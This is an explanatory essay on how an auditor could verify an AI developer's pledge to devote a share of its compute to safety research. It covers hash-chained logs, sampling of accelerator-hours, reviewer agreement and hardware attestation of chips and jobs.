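In Scher and Thiergart's version of compute accounting under a treaty, a data centre keeps a registry of what its chips did, inspectors verify as much of it as they can, and the operator then tries to show that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run. This suggests that an auditor checking a safety pledge can stop when the unverified hours are too few to change the result.

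### Append-only logs and timestamped hashes

All of these checks use the records as they are on the day of the audit, and by then the developer may have had months to edit them. An append-only log makes editing harder because the software accepts new entries only at the end. To correct a mistake, a researcher adds a new entry that refers to the old one, and both remain visible. But the developer runs the software, so the developer's administrators could still replace the whole file.

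A hash makes such a replacement detectable. It is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file of any length. Changing a single digit in the file gives a completely different string, and with a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same one. The developer can chain the hashes together by calculating each new one from the latest record and the hash before it:

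hash of record 2 = H(record 2, hash of record 1)

hash of record 3 = H(record 3, hash of record 2)

H stands for the hash function. The latest hash in the chain depends on every record so far. If the developer sends it to the auditor every hour, the auditor can store each one with its arrival time. The hash doesn't disclose the names of models or projects, but the developer should include a random number in each record so that nobody can test guesses about the record's contents.

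At the end of the quarter, the auditor receives the full log and recalculates the chain. Suppose that in March someone at the company changed the label on the example job of 2 January from "general research" to "safety". The hash of that record and every later hash would change, and they would no longer match the hashes the auditor received in January. The auditor would know that someone had altered the log and could narrow the change down to an hour's worth of records. It wouldn't know what the original record contained unless it also had a copy.

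Hashes don't protect against entries that were false from the start. If a product team labels its job "safety" when submitting it, the chain will preserve the false label. Hashes also can't reveal a job that was never logged, so the auditor still needs the inventory and the invoices. Up to an hour can pass between an event and the next hash, and the developer could change the record in that time without anyone noticing. Sending hashes more often shortens this gap and adds almost no overhead.

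The developer has to start sending hashes of its logs to someone outside the company before the audited period begins, because a hash it calculates today can't show whether someone edited last year's records. OpenAI could start now and protect its logs for the remaining months of the four-year pledge. Unless it was already sending hashes out, an auditor checking the months between July 2023 and that start would have to rely on old backups, invoices and the memories of the people who ran the jobs.

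## Testing the tally by sampling jobs

A ledger can be complete and unaltered and still contain false labels. To find them, auditors have to look at the jobs and work out what they were for, but a large developer runs far more jobs than they could read. Accountants have the same problem with invoices, so they examine a random sample and calculate how much error the rest could contain.

### Drawing accelerator-hours instead of jobs

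Giving every job the same chance of selection would waste most of the auditor's time. In the SAKURAONE cluster, for example, single-server jobs used under 2% of GPU time and the largest jobs used nearly three quarters. A random sample of 59 jobs would have included about 45 single-server jobs and about two of the largest.

Drawing accelerator-hours is better. The auditor lists the jobs labelled as safety and numbers their accelerator-hours consecutively, from 1 to 20 million in the running example. A computer picks a random number in that range, and the auditor reviews the job that contains that hour. The example job on 512 accelerators, which used 15,360 accelerator-hours in the quarter, has about a 1 in 1,300 chance of being picked at each draw. A job of eight accelerator-hours has a 1 in 2.5 million chance.

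Financial auditors call this monetary-unit sampling. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022), which covers audit sampling, lets the auditor treat each unit of money as the item to sample and then examine the balance that contains it. An invoice for €10,000 is therefore a thousand times as likely to be picked as one for €10. The more a company inflates an invoice, the more likely the auditor is to pick it, so the method is good at catching overstatement, which is also the main worry with a safety pledge.

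A job's label is usually right or wrong as a whole, unlike an invoice, which can be off by a few euros. The main exceptions are training runs that mix safety and product work. For those, the auditor can record what fraction of the claimed hours doesn't qualify.

### How many clean draws are enough

Suppose that a share *e* of the claimed hours is mislabelled. A random hour then belongs to a correctly labelled job with probability 1 − *e*. Each draw is a fresh pick from all 20 million hours, so the draws are independent, and the probability that *n* of them all come up clean is

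(1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If 5% of the hours are mislabelled, the probability of 59 clean draws is 0.95<sup>59</sup>, or 4.8%. With 58 draws it is 5.1%. So 59 is the smallest sample for which a claim with 5% or more of its hours mislabelled has less than a one-in-twenty chance of passing. An auditor who gets 59 clean draws can say with 95% confidence that at most 5% of the hours are mislabelled. The confidence level describes how often the method fails, not how likely this developer is to be honest. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 299 clean draws. The number of clean draws needed, *n*, is about 3 divided by the limit, *e*.

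The PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of U.S. listed companies, uses nearly the same numbers in an example in *AS 2315*. An auditor who checks 60 items for departures from a company's procedures and finds none may conclude that there is an acceptably low risk that the true rate of departures is above 5%.

The number of jobs in the ledger hardly affects the sample size needed. If the claim grew from 20 million to 200 million hours, 59 clean draws would still bound mislabelling at 5%, but that 5% would be 10 million hours instead of 1 million.

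In the running example, 59 draws with no mislabelled jobs support a figure of at least 19 million of the 20 million claimed hours, or 8.8% of the fleet's 216 million. With 299 such draws, the figure rises to at least 19.8 million, or 9.2%. The invented developer would miss a 10% pledge even if every label were right. For a lower pledge, the sample size needed depends on how many of the claimed hours could be mislabelled with the pledge still met.

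| Pledge | Hours needed (millions) | Mislabelled hours the claim can absorb (millions) | Clean draws needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 17.28 | 2.72 (13.6% of the claim) | 21 |
| 9% | 19.44 | 0.56 (2.8%) | 106 |
| 9.2% | 19.87 | 0.13 (0.6%) | 467 |

Very large jobs need separate treatment. A mislabelled job of 800,000 hours would be 4% of the claim, and 59 draws would miss it about 9% of the time. The PCAOB wants auditors to examine an item individually if they can't justify the risk of leaving it to sampling, for instance because an error in that item alone could exceed the total error they would tolerate. Under a 9% pledge, that means any job above 560,000 hours, but reviewing some smaller jobs individually as well may reduce the total number of reviews. Suppose the 30 largest safety jobs used 12 million of the 20 million hours. The auditor could review all 30 and then make 59 draws from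 the other 8 million hours. If none of the reviewed jobs is mislabelled, at most 5% of the 8 million, or 400,000 hours, is mislabelled, and the developer has at least 19.6 million safety hours, or 9.1% of the fleet. That takes 89 reviews instead of 106.

### When some draws fail

In a real audit, some draws will probably fail. If two of the 59 are product work, the best estimate is that 2/59, or 3.4%, of the claimed hours are mislabelled. The upper limit is 10.3%, the value of *e* at which two or fewer failures would happen only 5% of the time.

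| Failures in 59 draws | Best estimate of mislabelling | Upper limit at 95% confidence | Safety hours left at that limit (millions) | Share of the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 5.0% | 19.0 | 8.8% |
| 1 | 1.7% | 7.8% | 18.4 | 8.5% |
| 2 | 3.4% | 10.3% | 17.9 | 8.3% |

After a failure, the developer may ask the auditor to draw a few more jobs. An auditor who keeps drawing until the figures look acceptable will eventually pass claims that should fail. One remedy is to set a sample size in advance that allows for failures. A planned sample of 93 draws can contain one failure and still support "at most 5%", and a sample of 124 can contain two.

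*Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes a more flexible remedy that lets the auditor check the result after every draw. For each possible value of the mislabelled share, the method simulates a gambler who bets against that value, at odds that would be fair if it were the true one. In a fair game, a gambler has at most a one-in-twenty chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 20. When a gambler reaches that total, the auditor rules out the value that gambler bet against, so the range of remaining values shrinks as the reviews continue. The auditor can stop as soon as the range is narrow enough, without weakening the guarantee.

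The auditor also has to find out why a sampled job failed. Suppose both failures came from the team that trains products, and both jobs were labeled as safety work in the last week of March. IAASA suggests that when errors share a feature like this, the auditor may identify every item that has it and extend the tests to all of them. It adds that such errors may be intentional. Deliberate errors affect the estimate in the same way as careless ones, but they would also give the auditor a reason to doubt the developer's other records.

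The developer will often reply that the failed job was a one-off. Under the Irish standard, an auditor can accept that only in extremely rare circumstances, and only after doing extra work to establish that the error isn't representative. The standard also counts an item as an error if the auditor can't examine it as planned or in a suitable alternative way. A safety job whose code and proposal have disappeared would therefore fail, which gives the developer a good reason to keep them.

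### Reviewing one job

If the sample includes the example job that the "oversight-research" account submitted on 31 December, the reviewer needs more of the job's history than the scheduler recorded.

The check starts with the proposal and proof that it existed before the job started. In this invented case, the proposal is dated 10 December and describes a test of whether a small model can learn to find errors that researchers have deliberately put into a larger model's code. If it can, people could use small, trusted models to check the work of more capable ones. The proposal states that success will be measured by the share of planted errors found, and it includes a predicted result.

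Next, the reviewer opens the version of the code that the job reportedly ran and the configuration file, which lists settings such as the starting model, the length of training and the datasets. These should match the proposal. The reviewer also reads some randomly chosen training examples, because a dataset called "planted-errors" may not contain planted errors. To test whether the job really ran this code, the auditor can re-run part of the job.

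The reviewer then looks at the results and what people did with them. The training log shows which measures the team tracked during the job. Messages and later proposals show whether anyone discussed the outcome, and the storage system shows who copied the finished model. If the product team took the model a week later and released a version of it, the reviewer has to ask how much of the job was about oversight.

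Last, the reviewer interviews the person who submitted the job and, separately, a colleague who worked on it. The most useful questions are about the particular job, such as what surprised them or what they would have done if the experiment had failed, and general questions are less reliable. In a May 2026 review of part of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) concluded that a staff survey about the use of models provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. Its reasons included the survey's sample size and framing, and earlier METR research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to similar surveys. Asking researchers what share of their work is safety would probably have the same problems.

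| Evidence | Safety research | Relabelled product work | Pointless job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Written before the job, with a safety question | Written afterwards, or adapted from a product plan | Missing or too vague to test |
| Code and settings | Designed to answer the question | Almost the same as a product team's job | A repeat of an earlier job for no stated reason |
| Data | Chosen for the question | The product's usual mix | Whatever was available |
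| Results | Staff analysed a safety measure | Staff mainly followed general ability | Nobody opened them |
| What happened next | The result changed later work, or ended a line of work | The model went into a product | Nothing |

No single row is conclusive. Good researchers repeat experiments to check whether a result was luck, and a safety method that works may well end up in a product. A failed experiment can also look pointless at first, but if somebody wanted to know the answer, there are usually messages about the disappointing result or a changed plan for the next experiment.

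If each review takes two people four hours each, 59 reviews take 472 hours, or about 12 working weeks for one person. METR's recent visit to Anthropic took more than twice that much work. At eight hours per review, 299 reviews would take one person about 60 weeks, so most audits will probably have to settle for the smaller sample or one in between.

### Measuring disagreement between reviewers

Two people should review each job without seeing each other's verdicts, because one person's verdicts alone can't show how much the result depends on that person's opinion. The simplest measure is how often the two agree, but this can overstate their consistency because some agreement happens by chance. Suppose they review 100 jobs, each calls 90 of them safety, and they agree on 88. Two people who each said "safety" at random 90% of the time would still agree on about 82 jobs (81 where both said yes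 and one where both said no).

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p* is the observed agreement and *c* is the agreement expected by chance,

kappa = (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

Here kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.33. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so the 88% figure greatly overstates how well these reviewers agree.

A third reviewer can settle the disputed jobs, but the report should also show how much they affect the safety total. If the reviewers disagree about five of the 59 draws and accept the rest, the best estimate of the total is 20 million hours (9.3% of the fleet) if all five count and 18.3 million (8.5%) if none do. This gap is larger than the uncertainty from sampling error after 59 clean draws, and drawing more jobs wouldn't close it.

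Frequent disagreement may mean that the classification rule is bad. Westover and Sheffield want reasonable experts to largely agree on how a definition classifies an activity, even if they disagree about how useful it is. A low kappa in the first audit would be a good reason to add rulings on difficult jobs before the next period.

### Sampling jobs without the safety label

Most draws should come from the hours claimed as safety research, because false labels are easiest to find there. In an example disclosure by Dean and Larsen, capabilities research and development takes 64% of a company's compute, and other research and development takes 4%. If the company relabeled a sixteenth of the first category as the second, the second would double and half of it would be mislabeled. Six random draws from the second category would include at least one false label 98% of the time, while draws from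 the first would include none.

The auditor still needs to sample some jobs without the safety label, partly because a sample of labeled jobs can't reveal safety work that the developer failed to label. The PCAOB similarly says that to find items omitted from accounts, an auditor has to sample from a source that includes them.

A developer may have a motive to leave safety work out of the tally in the first year. If it has promised to double its safety share, a low starting figure makes the promise easier to keep. It could label few jobs as safety in the first year, then label the same sort of work more generously in the second. Sampling both the jobs labelled as safety and those that aren't, in both years, would expose this.

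Reviewers who know that every job is claimed as safety may start looking for reasons to agree. To test for this, the auditor can mix in research jobs not claimed as safety and hide the labels, though descriptions and account names will sometimes reveal them. If reviewers classify half of the added jobs as safety, they are applying the rule too loosely, and their verdicts on the claimed jobs are unreliable.

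The second sample gives a much less precise answer in hours. The invented developer has 190 million hours of jobs outside the safety categories. If 59 draws from those jobs include no safety work, up to 5% of the hours could still be unclaimed safety work. That is 9.5 million hours, almost half of the developer's claim. This imprecision matters little for a pledge that sets only a minimum, because the auditor can leave those hours uncounted. An accurate estimate of the true share would take several hundred draws, most of them from the 30 million hours of general research, where unclaimed safety work is most likely.

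### Freezing the ledger before the draw

The auditor must draw the sample only after the developer can no longer change the ledger. If the developer knew which 59 hours the auditor would check, it could label the jobs in those hours correctly and mislabel as much other work as it liked. All 59 checks would find no errors, and the formula's result would be meaningless.

The developer should therefore send the auditor the hash of the finished ledger before the two sides generate the random numbers. The numbers should come from a source that neither side controls, such as a public lottery held after the auditor has the hash. Brundage and colleagues want audit procedures to be reproducible wherever feasible, and this one would be, because anyone with the ledger and the lottery result could repeat the selection. The procedure also protects the developer from an auditor who picks jobs that look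 bad.

The proposals, code and messages behind the jobs need freezing too. Otherwise the developer could learn that the auditor had drawn a job and write a convincing proposal for it within a day. The developer can include a hash of each proposal in the job's ledger entry when the job starts. For records without hashes, the auditor can announce the draws a few at a time and ask for the files the same day.

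### What can go wrong with a clean sample

The formula assumes that reviewers recognise every mislabelled job they see. The PCAOB warns that an auditor can examine every item and still miss an error. If reviewers catch a false label with probability *d*, the chance of *n* clean draws rises to (1 − *de*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *d* is 70%, 59 clean draws support only the claim that at most 7.1% is mislabelled, which leaves 18.6 million hours, or 8.6% of the fleet. The auditor can estimate *d* by planting disguised product jobs among the files and measuring what share the reviewers catch.

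Many jobs in a ledger are closely related. A team may launch 200 runs that differ only in one setting, all under one proposal. The calculation still holds as long as each draw comes from the whole pool of claimed hours. But an auditor might try to save time by picking six projects at random and reviewing about ten jobs from each. If all the jobs in a project are right or wrong together, those 59 or 60 reviews count as only six draws, and six clean draws can't rule out that 39% of the hours are mislabelled. For a similar reason, IAASA says auditors can't ordinarily sample a block of neighbouring items, which tend to resemble each other more than they resemble the rest.

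Sampling helps little when a few very large runs make up most of the claim. The auditor can avoid sampling error by reviewing all of them, but the result may then depend on a single judgement. In the running example, misclassifying one run of 3 million hours changes the safety share by 1.4 percentage points. The purpose of such a run may also change partway through, so the auditor should read its configuration and results at several points and split the hours between purposes if necessary.

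The developer's staff will also learn what reviewers look for. After one or two audits, every job may come with a proposal containing a safety question and a prediction, quite possibly written by an AI model in a few seconds. Such a proposal can be genuine, but it is weaker evidence than it was in the first audit. Records that people made for other reasons are harder to fake in bulk. Complaints about a broken dataset, code review comments and arguments over who gets more accelerators all show what people thought they were doing.

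### Having AI systems review every job

An AI system could read the description, code and results of every job in the ledger. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) is the nearest recent test of such a system's judgement. It used DeepSeek language models to classify 69,290 conference papers by title and abstract. A cheap model first picked out the 8,374 papers that might be mainly about AI safety or AI ethics, and a model then assessed how central that concern was to each one. An auditor could screen a ledger in much the same way.

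Silva then had a model from a different family repeat both stages on samples. The two models agreed on 98% of the first-stage decisions, with a kappa of 0.89. On whether safety or ethics was central to a paper, they agreed 85% of the time, but kappa was only 0.46. Kappa fell partly because 77% of the screened papers passed, which makes chance agreement common. Another statistic that is less sensitive to this was 0.79. Still, the second question is much closer to the auditor's. Deciding whether safety is a paper's main purpose or a remark in the introduction is harder than telling a paper that might concern safety from one about something else, which is fairly easy.

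One of the study's authors also judged 131 labels on which the models disagreed, and sided with the study's own models on 96 of them (73%). On centrality, the figure was 29 out of 34. These results are encouraging, but they cover only disagreements, so they don't show mistakes that both models made. The researchers who wrote the papers also had no compute pledge to meet, whereas a developer with a pledge might write its job descriptions to suit the reviewing model.

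The definition of safety given to the model can matter as much as the model's skill. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) searched for papers with 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, used a language model to filter the matches, and sorted the remaining 6,442 papers by the keywords they contained. Silva's results agreed closely with this earlier study on ethics, but Silva's safety category was narrower because the earlier one included work on robustness and on explaining models' decisions. A developer that could choose the AI reviewer's instructions could therefore change its safety share without changing any labels.

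Even a fairly accurate AI reviewer shouldn't produce the final total. If it mislabeled 2% of the invented developer's 190 million other hours as safety research, it would wrongly add 3.8 million hours to the total, nearly a fifth of the claim. It is more useful for guiding human reviewers. For instance, when a sampled job fails review, the AI can search the whole ledger for other jobs with similar code or data.

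Shekhar and colleagues show how an auditor can use AI scores without trusting them. The AI scores every item for how wrong it is likely to be, and people review a random sample in which larger items are more likely to be drawn. Because the AI has scored the whole ledger, the auditor knows what average score to expect from a draw. If the sampled items happen to score higher than that, the auditor can adjust the estimate of error downwards. The method uses the human verdicts to set the size of the adjustment and to ignore scores that turn out to be uninformative. The statistical guarantee holds however bad the scores are. In simulations with 200 invented transactions, good scores noticeably reduced the number of human reviews.

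That guarantee assumes the human verdicts are correct, so it doesn't cover mistakes by the reviewers. The savings also depend on the scores staying informative. A developer that knew the auditor's model and the instructions given to it could rewrite its job descriptions until they got good scores. The auditor should keep both secret until the developer has frozen the ledger.

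## Attestation by the chips and servers themselves

An append-only log can show that someone changed a record, but not that the record was accurate when the developer's own software wrote it. Remote attestation gives the auditor a few facts directly from the hardware. A chip signs a short report about itself with a key that its owner isn't supposed to be able to read or copy, and the auditor checks the signature remotely. Cloud customers already use this to confirm that a rented machine is in the state the provider claims. But it wasn't designed to count accelerator-hours, so it needs several additions before it can support a developer's claim about compute.

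### From a key in the chip to a signed report

*Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) describes the procedure for the H100. It begins at the factory, where NVIDIA burns a private key into fuses in each chip. Only the holder of a private key can sign with it, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. NVIDIA keeps the public key, destroys all other copies of the private key, and issues a certificate to show that the pair belongs to a genuine NVIDIA chip.

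When the chip starts up, it runs firmware, the low-level software that operates the hardware. A feature called secure boot lets it load only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. The chip also calculates a hash of each layer of this software, a step called measurement. At every full reset, the chip creates a new key for signing reports and certifies it with its permanent key.

The auditor then sends a fresh random number, and the chip includes it in the report before signing. Without that number, a developer could save a good report in January and send it again in March, after changing the firmware. Nertney specifies at least 128 bits, which is too many to guess. In NVIDIA's procedure, the software that requests the report also generates the number, so the auditor should run that software itself. Otherwise, the developer could choose the number.

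Finally, the auditor or NVIDIA's online attestation service checks that the certificates lead back to NVIDIA, that NVIDIA hasn't revoked them and that the signature is valid. It also compares the measurements with the approved values for that chip and driver version, which NVIDIA calls "golden measurements". A mismatch can occur without cheating, and NVIDIA's procedure lets the checking party accept mismatches it already knows about. For an audit, the two sides should agree on those exceptions in advance.

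### Trusted execution environments

A genuine chip with approved firmware can still run any program. To learn about the program, the auditor needs evidence from the server's main processor (CPU), which starts the job and sends work to the accelerators. Many recent CPUs can create a trusted execution environment, an area that the hardware isolates and encrypts so that even the machine's operator can't read or change its contents.

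*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains how an accelerator joins this environment. The CPU must support Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV, which isolate a whole virtual machine (software that behaves like a separate computer). The CPU and the accelerator then exchange encrypted data, either through shared memory that outsiders can see but not decipher or, if both support it, over a directly encrypted link.

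The CPU signs its own report, which includes a measurement of the software the virtual machine started with. Intel recommends attesting the CPU and the accelerator together, which it considers more secure than attesting the accelerator alone. A compute audit needs both reports, because the accelerator's report mainly covers NVIDIA's software and the CPU's covers software the developer chose.

NVIDIA has gradually extended this protection to more accelerators at once. Its mode for servers with eight H100s or H200s also attests the four switches connecting them, but leaves the traffic between accelerators unencrypted to keep it fast. The newer B200 and B300 systems encrypt that traffic too, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*.

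A job on 512 accelerators still needs 64 such servers, and the auditor must confirm that all 64 were working on the same job. In the abstract of a June talk at the CC Summit (2026), NVIDIA described a solution that spans several servers for its rack-sized Vera Rubin system. NVIDIA also said it is a challenge to attest dozens of accelerators, CPUs and switches as one trusted system.

### What the reports contain

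| Question | Accelerator's report | CPU's report |
|---|---|---|
| Is this a genuine chip? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it have approved firmware? | Yes | Yes |
| Is the protected mode on? | Yes | Yes |
| What software did the virtual machine start with? | No | Yes |
| Which program ran after that? | No | Only if the starting software was set up to record it |
| How many hours did the job take? | No | No |
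| What was the job for? | No | No |

A user asked about this gap on NVIDIA's developer forum, in a post titled *Can H100/H200 CC attestation give us info about which specific process ran*. As the user understood it, the accelerator's report covers the firmware and driver and confirms that the chip is in protected mode. The user wanted to know whether the report could also identify the process, container or model that had run at a given time.

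Attestation reports don't record how long an accelerator ran, because attestation typically happens once, at start-up, before the model's owner sends the key that decrypts the model. The owner wants to know whether the machine is safe to use and doesn't need a record of its running time. An accelerator that ran for five minutes could have produced the same report as one that ran for five weeks, apart from their identities and random numbers.

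### Adding a meter and a link to the ledger

To turn these reports into accelerator-hours, the auditor needs signed records of when each job started and stopped, a meter that the developer can't alter, and a link between the program and its ledger entry.

A hash can link an attestation report to a job's ledger entry. Trusted execution environments generally let software add a small piece of data to the report before the hardware signs it. When a job starts, the launching software could hash the program, its settings, the dataset, the starting model, the ledger entry and the identities of the accelerators. The CPU would sign that hash along with the auditor's random number. If the developer later changed the label in the ledger entry, or showed the auditor a different program, the hashes wouldn't match.

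A program can also load more code after it starts, which the first hash would not cover. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes work by the companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab on records of how a model was trained. In EQTY Lab's design, hardware keys sign a record of a temporary key and the software the machine starts with. The temporary key then signs any code or data loaded later. An auditor who receives the full log can check that nothing else went into the job.

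The auditor's own server should record when each report arrives, because the developer controls the clocks on its machines. With reports only at the start and end of a job, a developer could halt the job after the first report and resume it just before the last. The auditor can prevent this by sending new random numbers at unpredictable times while the job runs. If it sent one about every ten minutes, a 512-accelerator job that stopped unnoticed might get credit for roughly 85 extra accelerator-hours. That would be 0.5% of a 36-hour job and a much larger share of a one-hour job, but small jobs use little of the fleet's total.

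The meter is harder to protect. This kind of protection, called confidential computing, normally shields a customer's program from the machine's operator. In a compute audit, the developer is the customer and often also the operator. A developer with full control inside the virtual machine could alter the meter after start-up without affecting the start-up measurement. The start-up software would therefore have to lock out the developer's administrators, and the auditor would have to read that software before approving its hash.

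Chip identities make it easy for the auditor to catch some errors, such as an accelerator that appears in two jobs at once or is logged for more than the 2,160 hours in a 90-day quarter. But Nertney explains that the H100 switches off its performance counters in the protected mode, because an attacker could use them to infer what the program is doing. The developer could still report reserved hours, but the ledger would lack most of its utilisation data.

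### Workload certificates

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that each chip also produce a signed certificate for every piece of work it does. Their paper is about agreements between states, but it cites Kahn's 2024 reporting as evidence that AI companies sometimes fall short of commitments to invest in safety.

In their scheme, a developer loading a job declares whether it is training or inference and where the model and data will be in memory. System software protected by secure boot then checks the declaration against the code and data moving through the cluster. Inspecting only what goes in and comes out isn't enough, because someone could disguise one model as part of another file. The software can also check that the job has a required property, such as a certain score on a safety test, and either sign the result or sign a log for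 the auditor to examine later.

A developer could still hand over some certificates and keep others back. Baker and colleagues suggest that each chip keep a count of the certificates it makes. If a chip's count is 412 and the developer hands over 400, the auditor knows that 12 are missing. They also suggest including the GPU-hours used in each certificate. If the auditor knows how many chips the developer has, the developer must disclose every certificate to account for all of the chips' time.

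That last option is close to a compute ledger with hardware signatures. It would expose a secret training run, which matters more for a treaty than for a safety pledge. Under a pledge, counting unexplained hours as non-safety work already removes the developer's reason to hide product jobs.

Checking the declarations is the difficult part. Baker and colleagues say that identifying a job's code, models and data is an open research problem when the developer may have disguised them. A company under a voluntary audit has less reason to disguise a model than a state breaking a treaty, and it can give the auditor the source code. The simpler hashes and start and stop records would probably be enough for a safety pledge.

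### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes using separate hardware for the checking. The design, called flexHEG, encloses an AI chip with a small "guarantee processor" that handles all data going in or out. If someone tries to open the enclosure, sensors trigger deletion of the secret keys. The owner could also configure the device to disable the chip permanently. The processor's design would be public because rival states would have to trust the device.

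The guarantee processor issues signed receipts for computing work. If several devices contribute operations to a result, another receipt can give the total, and a further one can show only that the total is below some limit. The auditor gets a verified total without learning what each device did. Petrie and colleagues count operations, but the same method could add up hours. The invented developer could prove that at least 2.7% of its hours went to jobs on an agreed list of research and evaluation projects, without revealing the name or size of any of them.

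Copying their method exactly would overstate the compute spent on safety, however. To find the compute behind a trained model, they follow the receipts back to the model's random starting point and add up everything that contributed. Suppose a safety team spends 3,200 accelerator-hours studying a product model that took 30 million hours to train. This method would include the model's training in the history of the team's result and credit the safety project with more than 30 million hours. The receipts for a safety pledge should cover only the work done in the job itself.

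FlexHEG can't determine which jobs belong on the list either. Petrie and colleagues write that intent isn't a technical property that a chip can detect. Their example is a search for security flaws, which looks the same whether the goal is to repair the flaws or exploit them. They hope that better understanding of AI systems will make more such distinctions technical. That might eventually help distinguish some kinds of safety training from ordinary training, but it seems unlikely to help with two identical experiments run for different reasons.

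The full design would take years to deploy. *Technical Options* estimates one to four years to add the hardware to all leading chip designs, then another 2.7 to 3.9 years until the previous generation is no longer useful for the most advanced AI development. If manufacturers started at the end of 2026, both steps would be complete between about September 2030 and late 2034. Even then, older chips would remain in use and count toward the fleet's total.

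*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* also considers faster routes, such as replacing a server's network card with one that does the checks, updating firmware, or relying on software in today's trusted execution environments. Software is the quickest option, but it can't stop a developer from running other jobs outside those environments. Petrie and colleagues concede that inspections, whistleblowers and similar methods might make flexHEG unnecessary where the parties trust each other enough. A company and an auditor it has invited in probably have that much trust.

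### What exists and what needs research

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) rates 20 mechanisms for governing AI through hardware, using four categories. "Currently deployable" mechanisms have working systems or prototypes, and "near-term" ones could be built without fundamental research. Those rated "requires R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones are only concepts. The mechanisms most useful for verifying a compute claim fall into the first three categories.

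| Mechanism | What it would tell the auditor | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | How many accelerator-hours the developer rented | Currently deployable |
| Physical inspection | Which chips are in the building | Currently deployable |
| Chip registry | Which chips may be missing from the inventory | Near-term |
| Remote attestation on commercial hardware | Which chip answered and what software it started with | Near-term |
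| Workload attestation on accelerators | Which program ran | Requires R&D |
| Metering on the chip | How much computing it did | Requires R&D |
| FlexHEG receipts | Verified totals across many chips | Requires R&D |

The rating for workload attestation refers to equipment strong enough for a regulator or treaty body to rely on. Ansari concludes that trusted execution environments suit small jobs on one GPU better than the largest training runs, citing the lack of support for jobs on several accelerators as the main limitation. NVIDIA already supported eight accelerators by then, so that reason was out of date. The rating still seems fair for jobs that span dozens of servers, but an auditor can now use commercial equipment to attest a job on a single eight-accelerator server.

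Ansari compares three designs for metering. One spreads thousands of tiny security circuits across the chip, another uses flexHEG's enclosed guarantee processor, and the cheapest adapts the performance counters that chips already have. The counters are also the easiest to tamper with, because engineers designed them for debugging. Ansari recommends the counters for cooperative companies in the near term and the guarantee processor for treaties. But the H100 turns its counters off in its fully protected mode, so NVIDIA would have to give the meter a protected way to read them.

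### A test of attested evaluations

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that proves a particular evaluation ran on a particular model. The model's owner and the evaluator don't have to show each other their files. Each first checks an attestation from a fresh trusted execution environment. The owner then sends the environment the model, and the evaluator sends it the test program and questions, all encrypted so that only that environment can decrypt them.

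The environment hashes all three, runs the test, and produces a single result. It signs a statement linking the hashes to the result and posts it to a public log. The developer can't substitute an easier test or a better-behaved model without changing a hash.

The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model from Meta, on CPUs in Amazon's cloud. To save memory, the researchers used a compressed version that stores each number in four bits. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three tests and compared the results with those of the uncompressed model on a GPU.

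| | Compressed model in the trusted environment | Uncompressed model on a GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on a knowledge test | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.6% |

The attested run cost about 48 times as much per token. The paper's introduction gives 21.7 times, but according to the detailed results, that figure compares the GPU with an ordinary CPU that has no trusted environment. Most of the extra cost came from using CPUs, and Schnabl and colleagues expected that a GPU with confidential computing could reduce the ratio to about five. The lower accuracy came partly from compressing the model, so a real audit should test the version the developer uses.

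This would work well for the dangerous-capability evaluations in the invented ledger. The auditor could prove which test ran on which model and publish the score without releasing the questions, but would need to use the meter to learn how many hours the tests took.

A verifier would also have to decide whether each test counts as safety research. Schnabl and colleagues chose three tests from their list of "common AI safety benchmarks", including MMLU, a set of exam questions that developers mostly use to measure general knowledge. Under most sensible rules for a safety pledge, running MMLU on a product model would count as product work. The attestation would be equally valid whether the run was recorded as safety research or product work.

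### An attested interpretability job

Suppose the invented developer has installed all these additions. In February 2027 its interpretability team runs a job on 64 accelerators for 50 hours, or 3,200 accelerator-hours, to break a product model's internal activity into separate patterns. According to its proposal, the team wants to find patterns that appear when the model gives an answer it "knows" to be false, so that monitors can watch for them.

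When the job ends, the auditor has signed reports from eight servers. The reports show that 64 different, genuine accelerators took part and that approved firmware and the approved metering software were in place. They also contain hashes of the program, the dataset and the product model, and link those hashes to the ledger entry labelled "safety". The auditor's own clock confirms the 50 hours to within a few minutes. Unless someone has defeated the hardware's protections, the auditor can accept the 3,200 accelerator-hours without relying on the scheduler.

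The reports would also make a later review of the job more reliable. A reviewer can calculate the hash of the code in the developer's storage and compare it with the signed hash. If they match, the reviewer is reading the code that ran, not a version that someone wrote after learning that the auditor had selected the job. The same check works for the dataset. But a hash doesn't show what a file contains, so somebody still has to read it.

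The auditor doesn't yet know whether the job was safety research. A product team that wanted to find the patterns behind well-written code and strengthen them in the next release could run the same program on the same model with a different dataset. The program's hash would be identical, so the auditor would have to read the data to tell the jobs apart.

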